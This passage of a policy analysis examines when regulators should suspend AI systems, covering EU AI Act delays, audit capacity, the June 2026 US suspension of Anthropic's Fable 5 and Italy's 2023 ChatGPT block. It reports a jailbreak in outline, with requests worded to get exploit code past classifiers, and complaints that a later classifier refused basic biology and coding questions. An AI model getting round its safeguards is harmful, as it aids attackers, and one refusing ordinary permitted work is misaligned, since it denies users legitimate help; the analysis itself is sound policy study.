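The EU has since postponed its deadlines for AI too. The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for listed uses, such as hiring, and a year later for AI in regulated products. An amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it said that the technical standards for showing compliance were late and that member states had been slow to designate supervisory authorities and certification bodies. The delay was also part of a wider effort to reduce the regulatory burden on companies, so capacity was not the only motive.

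The main shortage was of methods. The providers of most listed systems assess their own products, so they didn't have to wait for inspectors. But a company that makes hiring software had no agreed standard for how much testing and documentation was enough, and more auditors wouldn't have supplied one.

After two such extensions, companies have some reason to doubt the next deadline. If lawmakers set a date for unverified systems to stop, and few systems can be verified by then, a vendor may reasonably expect another postponement and put off the work. The threat is more believable if it covers fewer systems, because officials could realistically carry it out.

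Some US agencies don't have enough staff to supervise even the AI they already use. Rojas, the Agriculture Department official who called keeping a human in the loop "untenable", blamed a lack of resources and contract support. He proposes having AI tools do the work and report back to staff, and he thinks vendors will have to get much better at building AI into the tools the department buys. Will reports that at the same event in October 2026, Natalie Buda Smith of the Library of Congress said the library often receives more proposals for AI experiments than it can take on, because each needs a lot of support. An official from the National Nuclear Security Administration said the agency uses only specific models and monitors them continuously.

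These are conference remarks, not a survey of staffing, but they suggest that agencies that can't spare staff to watch a system will also struggle to test it. That may be one reason so many were unready for the April deadline. Using fewer models is a practical way to reduce the work, though a fault in any of them would then affect more of an agency's tools.

### Whether suspension pays for its own checks

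Supporters of suspension reply that capacity can grow. Suppose a vendor's product earns $50,000 a day. A limited audit costs no more than six to twelve days of lost sales, so if the authorities suspend the product, the vendor has every reason to pay for an audit and hand over its documents promptly. Auditing firms will hire more people once they see the demand. As the old drugs showed, a company that can keep selling during a review has much less reason to hurry.

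There are signs that pressure increases the capacity to verify. In September 2026, after a run of incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic promised independent evaluators access to their models before release, and Anthropic set up an evaluation practice with the consultancy Accenture. But they acted under public and political pressure, without anyone suspending their customers' products.

Money also speeds up some parts of a check more than others. OpenAI could give the Hugging Face investigators $400,000 worth of computing almost at once, but experienced evaluators take years to train. Kalkar and colleagues describe the existing pool of evaluators as small and closely tied to the developers' staff. They also find that the criteria and institutions for certifying evaluators do not exist yet.

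Several US states are trying to build a profession of independent verification organisations, licensed bodies of experts that judge whether AI systems meet set requirements. Connecticut is starting a pilot with up to five of them. California will let organisations apply for official recognition by 2028, but doesn't require anyone to use them. Illinois will require annual outside audits of large frontier developers from 2028. A suspension ordered before then would have to rely mostly on evaluators already working.

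The medical device rules are strong evidence that payment alone would not solve the problem. Manufacturers were paying for the checks and stood to lose their market, yet capacity was still too low six years after the law passed.

A check can also be weaker when the vendor pays for it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. An AI vendor eager to end a suspension would also be tempted to switch evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues therefore propose requiring companies to pay into a common fund, run by an administrator who chooses the evaluator. Part of the money would stay in reserve for incidents and retesting, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could block its use.

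American drug regulation suggests that this can work, and also how it can go wrong. Since 1992, companies have paid fees towards the FDA's reviews, and the agency has committed to targets for completing them. According to the FDA, the long argument over slow approvals then died down. But for the first ten years, the law let the FDA spend the fees only on reviewing applications, not on monitoring the safety of drugs already on sale, so capacity grew where companies wanted quick decisions. A fund for checking AI would need to set money aside for dangerous systems whose owners are in no hurry to have them checked, including tools that agencies build for themselves and open models that no vendor is trying to get back on the market.

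## What suspensions have cost and what they have prevented

A suspension uses up reviewers' time and takes a system away from its users, so it is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than it causes. Government orders have twice led a developer to switch off a well-known AI model for several weeks, in Italy in 2023 and in the United States in June 2026. Researchers have measured some of what users lost in both cases, but it is much harder to find out what harm the suspensions prevented.

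### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Both are built on the same model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Fable 5 had several more safeguards than Mythos 5, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking.

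Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told US officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The researchers had worded their requests so that the model pointed out weaknesses in software and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one.

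On Friday 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that it now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The letter arrived at 5.21 p.m. Washington time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Willison (2026), in a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's statement, reports that he was querying Fable 5 about once a minute with a script and lost access at 9.59 p.m.

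An order about foreigners led within five hours to a blanket suspension of both models, regardless of what customers were using them for. Anthropic's other models remained available.

### Two accounts of the danger

The government's official reason, given in Lutnick's letter, was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models (Freifeld and Shepardson, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Reuters). Officials also said the jailbreak unlocked dangerous hacking abilities (Fortune, 2026). David Sacks, a White House adviser, said in a post reported by Fortune that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an unnamed official complained that Anthropic knew a jailbreak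 was possible and released the model anyway.

Anthropic replied that the government had approved the release, and that the jailbreak gave access only to routine defensive work. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several less capable models, including Anthropic's Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same weaknesses. All eight models the company tested could also write the same code to exploit one of those weaknesses. A source at the company told Axios that officials had called at 1 p.m. on the Friday and given it 90 minutes to take the models down, without explaining the threat.

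Both sides had reasons to present the facts in their own favour. Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public and wanted its best product back, and it ran the comparison with other models itself. The administration had been feuding with the company since Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and it had to justify a drastic order. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, thought the response was "way out of line" with Amazon's report, but Anthropic had shown her the report. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. According to S&P Global (2026), he also said that no other department had to review it. Outsiders can't read the evaluation, so it doesn't settle the argument.

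The two sides may also have been worried about different things. Anthropic compared what Amazon's researchers had got out of Fable 5 with what other models could do, and anyone with the report and the eight models could test its claim by repeating the comparison. But an official told Axios that other models were not a threat because they fell short of the level Mythos had set, which suggests that the government was concerned about what a better jailbreak might make possible. Anthropic's evidence on this is weaker. Testers had spent thousands of hours without finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of hacking abilities, but the company thought somebody would probably find one eventually.

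The order did not fit its official reason well. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick relied on a rule about military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, yet barred nearly all foreigners. The essay also argues that using the model may not count as an export, because export rules cover the "release" of technology, and someone who types a question and reads the answer never sees the model's code or its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later.

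### What the government obtained

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, which he reserved the right to change "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because the government knew who would be using it. Fable 5 was open to anyone, so its return depended on the safeguards.

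Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if the company broke these promises or circumstances changed (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

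The most concrete result was a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The company also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it makes those attacks, and how easily others could find it. If the scale had existed in June, the argument might have been only about how much the jailbreak added to existing tools.

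The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a newsletter article that discloses a tie to Amazon's board, reports complaints that Fable 5 had started refusing basic biology questions and restricting more coding work.

It isn't clear how much of this required a suspension. Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5 before its release. If Sacks is right that Amodei refused to act, switching the model off made the company do within three weeks what it had refused to do when asked. But if Anthropic is right that it had 90 minutes and no details, officials never properly tried a milder measure, such as sending the suspect kind of request to Opus 4.8 while the company worked on a fix. The government did gain influence over other developers. OpenAI limited the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners at the government's request, and Kessler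 told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal".

### What users lost

In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) used the suspension as a natural experiment. She followed 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 during the three days it was available and compared them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. She measured the share of their pull requests (proposed code changes) that were merged into the program within seven days.

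Fable 5 had scored about 11 percentage points higher than Opus 4.8 on a standard coding test. But the share of the programmers' changes that were accepted was only 1.4 points higher when they had access to Fable 5 than during the suspension, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher. They also proposed about as many changes during the suspension, opening an average of 5.0 each per day, compared with 4.8 before the release and 5.2 after the suspension.

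Hua's measure could easily miss a real loss. Before Fable 5 came out, these programmers already got 93 per cent of their changes accepted, which left little room for improvement. In a sample she examined more closely, the same person proposed and accepted the change in 95 per cent of cases, so acceptance shows only that the programmer was satisfied. One of her many alternative calculations, which gave each programmer equal weight, found a significant difference of 3.6 points. Even so, a large loss of output seems unlikely.

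The suspension probably disrupted these users little because they could switch to a good substitute and had had access to Fable 5 for only three days. Gartner, a consultancy, made the same point about companies. Some companies still had work to do that weekend. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised clients to look for internal tools that called either model, including tools that adopt the latest model automatically. Losing a model that hospitals had built into forty tools over two years would be far more disruptive.

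Security teams may have lost more than ordinary programmers. *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (Axios, 2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter arguing that the order weakened American defences. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised the letter. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access to Mythos through Anthropic's programme for defenders. A two-week delay in finding a weakness does damage only if an attacker finds it first, and outsiders would rarely learn that one had.

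### Italy's block of ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority issued an order against ChatGPT on 30 March 2023, after a leak exposed some users' conversations and payment details. The authority objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and had no apparent legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models. ChatGPT also sometimes gave false information about people, and OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms excluded children under 13. The authority did not have to show that ChatGPT had injured anyone, because the unlawful use of personal data is itself a wrong under European data protection law.

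To get the service restored after four weeks, OpenAI published a notice explaining which personal data it used for training. It gave Europeans a form to object to that use and a way to have false statements about themselves deleted, though it said it could not yet correct them. New users had to give their date of birth, and existing Italian users had to confirm that they were adults or had a parent's consent. But the block couldn't remove what the model had already learned from Italians' data.

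Within weeks of Italy's ban, the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky published the first study of its effect on output, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). They compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in Italy and other European countries before and after the ban. The Italians' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered.

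Kreitmeir and Raschky also examined daily Google searches and the use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. They compared Italy with a weighted mix of other countries that had followed the same trend before the ban. Interest in tools for getting around the block rose significantly. They concluded that users had adapted quickly and that adapting had disrupted their work. The timing supports this, but the data didn't show which programmers had used ChatGPT or evaded the block.

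Later research has not confirmed the dramatic first figure. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), Kreitmeir and Raschky measured the quantity and quality of code produced by more than 36,000 GitHub users. After the ban, less experienced Italians briefly produced more and better code. Experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks, although Hua notes that their overall output did not change. In *Beyond Code* (2025), Bonabi and colleagues compared 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal and reached a different conclusion. They estimated that access to ChatGPT raised output by 6.4 per cent, mostly among novices.

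The studies therefore disagree even on whether the ban hurt or helped beginners. They used different measures and comparison countries, and a change of a few per cent is hard to detect in four weeks that include Easter. For a manager planning a suspension, the useful finding is that programmers who lost ChatGPT recovered within days, though they seem to have done so partly by evading the ban.

### Where users go instead

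Italians who reached ChatGPT through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from another country, were still giving OpenAI personal data. For them, the block removed none of the risk the authority was worried about, and their VPN provider could now also see some of their internet traffic.

Fable 5's users mostly stayed within the rules. Of the changes during the suspension in which Hua could identify a Claude model, 75 per cent named Opus 4.8. But Anthropic says that Opus 4.8 could find the same software weaknesses as Fable 5, and that Fable 5's safeguards were better than those of any earlier model. If both claims are true, anyone who wanted the ability shown in Amazon's report could keep using it throughout the nineteen days, with weaker safeguards. Hua couldn't see what tools the programmers used for most of their work, so some may have moved to models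 from other developers.

A hospital that switches off its letter-writing tool faces the same problem, because a clerk who is behind with the letters can paste a patient's notes into a free chatbot at home. In a 2025 survey across 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, almost half the employees who used AI at work admitted using it in ways that broke their employer's rules. This suggests that many people will use an unapproved tool when it is convenient, although the survey did not cover suspensions.

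Even a little use of unapproved chatbots can cancel out what a suspension gains. In the worked comparison, stopping a minor tool avoided an expected 2 points of harm a week. Suppose doing the same work on an unapproved chatbot causes 20 points of expected harm a week, because it puts patients' records outside the hospital's control. Then the suspension increases expected harm if staff do more than a tenth of the work that way. The hospital can reduce this risk by offering an approved substitute on the first night, though the substitute also needs checking for its new use.

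Substitution can happen between countries too. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026). An opinion piece from CEPA, a think tank, claims that customers in Europe and Asia are now turning to other suppliers, and that Chinese open models attract them because no government can suddenly ban their use. The piece overstates how safe these models are from bans, since Washington ordered its civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products weeks later. But no developer can recall a model that customers have downloaded, so if the June order did push some customers to open models, it made a future suspension less effective.

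### Losing the skill to work without AI

Programmers don't forget how to program after using an AI system for three days before it is suspended, but when people have used a system for months, the staff who are supposed to replace it may have become worse at the job.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at four Polish centres that at the end of 2021 had introduced an AI system for spotting growths. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after.

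Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients. Afterwards, when they worked without AI, the figure was 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex and other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31 per cent lower. Each of the nineteen doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

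This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. The two periods had different patients. The centres were also much busier in the later period, with 1,382 examinations with and without AI, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than they had without it before it was introduced. That makes it more likely that the patients or the workload had changed as well. The study also doesn't show whether the doctors would have recovered after a few weeks without AI.

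Even a weaker effect would matter to the hospital. In the worked comparison, switching off the ward alarm did little harm if nurses could do everything the alarm did. The hospital would probably judge whether they could by how well they managed before the alarm was installed. If they now notice a fifth fewer deteriorating patients than before, roughly the relative drop in the Polish study, the plan protects patients less than it appears to, and nobody will find out until the alarm is off.

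Regular practice could help. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, after it found that errors in manual flying had increased. The hospital could have nurses work some shifts without seeing the alarm's warnings, while a colleague monitors the warnings as a safeguard. This would maintain the nurses' skill and test the backup, as the banks are doing with their backups for AI agents. Planned breaks make a later emergency suspension safer than it would be after long, unbroken reliance on the alarm.

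### Measuring harm that didn't happen

The harm that a suspension avoids depends on two rates:

avoided harm = *T* × (*h*<sub>on</sub> − *h*<sub>off</sub>)

Here *T* is how long the suspension lasts, *h*<sub>on</sub> is the weekly harm there would have been if the system had kept running, and *h*<sub>off</sub> is the weekly harm without it, including harm from whatever people use instead. During a suspension, only *h*<sub>off</sub> can be observed. *h*<sub>on</sub> has to be estimated, and a few weeks without an incident provide very little evidence about it. If a jailbroken model would lead to a serious attack once a year on average, the chance of getting through nineteen days without one is about 95 per cent even if the model stays on. At ten attacks a year, it is still 59 per cent.

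Medicine provides an example of useful data on a suspension. In April 2021, US health officials paused Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine for ten days after reports of a rare clotting disorder. By the end of the pause they had confirmed 15 cases among about 8 million doses, or about two per million. With counts of both doses and cases, they could estimate how many cases each week of the pause avoided and compare that with the number of infections the vaccine would have prevented.

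For Fable 5, the equivalent of doses would be the number of times people tried the reported technique, and cases would be the attacks that followed. Anthropic may have had some of this information, because it required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. It could have searched the records from 9 to 12 June for similar requests, but its account of the episode does not include such a count. By mid-July, it may have deleted the records from the days before the suspension.

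An operator has better options if it plans ahead.

| Method | How the hospital could use it | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | The ward alarm keeps running, but only a researcher sees its warnings and compares them with what happened to the patients | Running the system is itself dangerous, as with a hidden instruction |
| Replaying old cases | Once someone finds the fault, the hospital reruns past inputs and counts the wrong outputs | Nobody kept the inputs or the old version |
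| Staggered return | The hospital restores a tool to randomly chosen wards first and compares them with the rest | Harm is rare, or spreads between wards |
| Comparison with others | It compares its own patients with those of a hospital that left the tool on | The two hospitals differ in other ways |

Silent running is the most informative of these for the alarm, because it lets the hospital count both the patients a faulty alarm would have missed and those it would have caught but the nurses missed. Someone must have the authority to alert staff if a patient is in danger. The hospital would learn nothing about the network tool this way, because it can't let the tool take dangerous actions just to count them.

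Organisations rarely collect data on the effects of suspensions, partly because those who could do so have little to gain. An official who ordered a suspension doesn't want to learn that it prevented nothing, and a developer doesn't want to publish how often people misused its model. The evidence is also scattered. A developer sees the requests but not what users did with the answers, while the victim of an attack sees the damage but may never learn which model helped to cause it. In security cases, publishing the details could teach others the technique. Systems also usually return with changes, as Fable 5 did with its new classifier, so comparing harm before and after a suspension can't separate the effect of the suspension from that of the changes.

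Most of these obstacles are easier to overcome if the suspension order requires the data to be collected. Whoever orders a suspension could tell the developer to keep its logs and the suspended version, and have an outside team put rival models through the tests that prompted the order. California's 2026 proposal would have the state's emergency services office investigate after each shutdown, and that office could ask for both the preserved material and the tests. In June, testing Opus 4.8 this way might have shown within days whether Fable 5 had given Amazon's researchers anything that Opus 4.8 would not.
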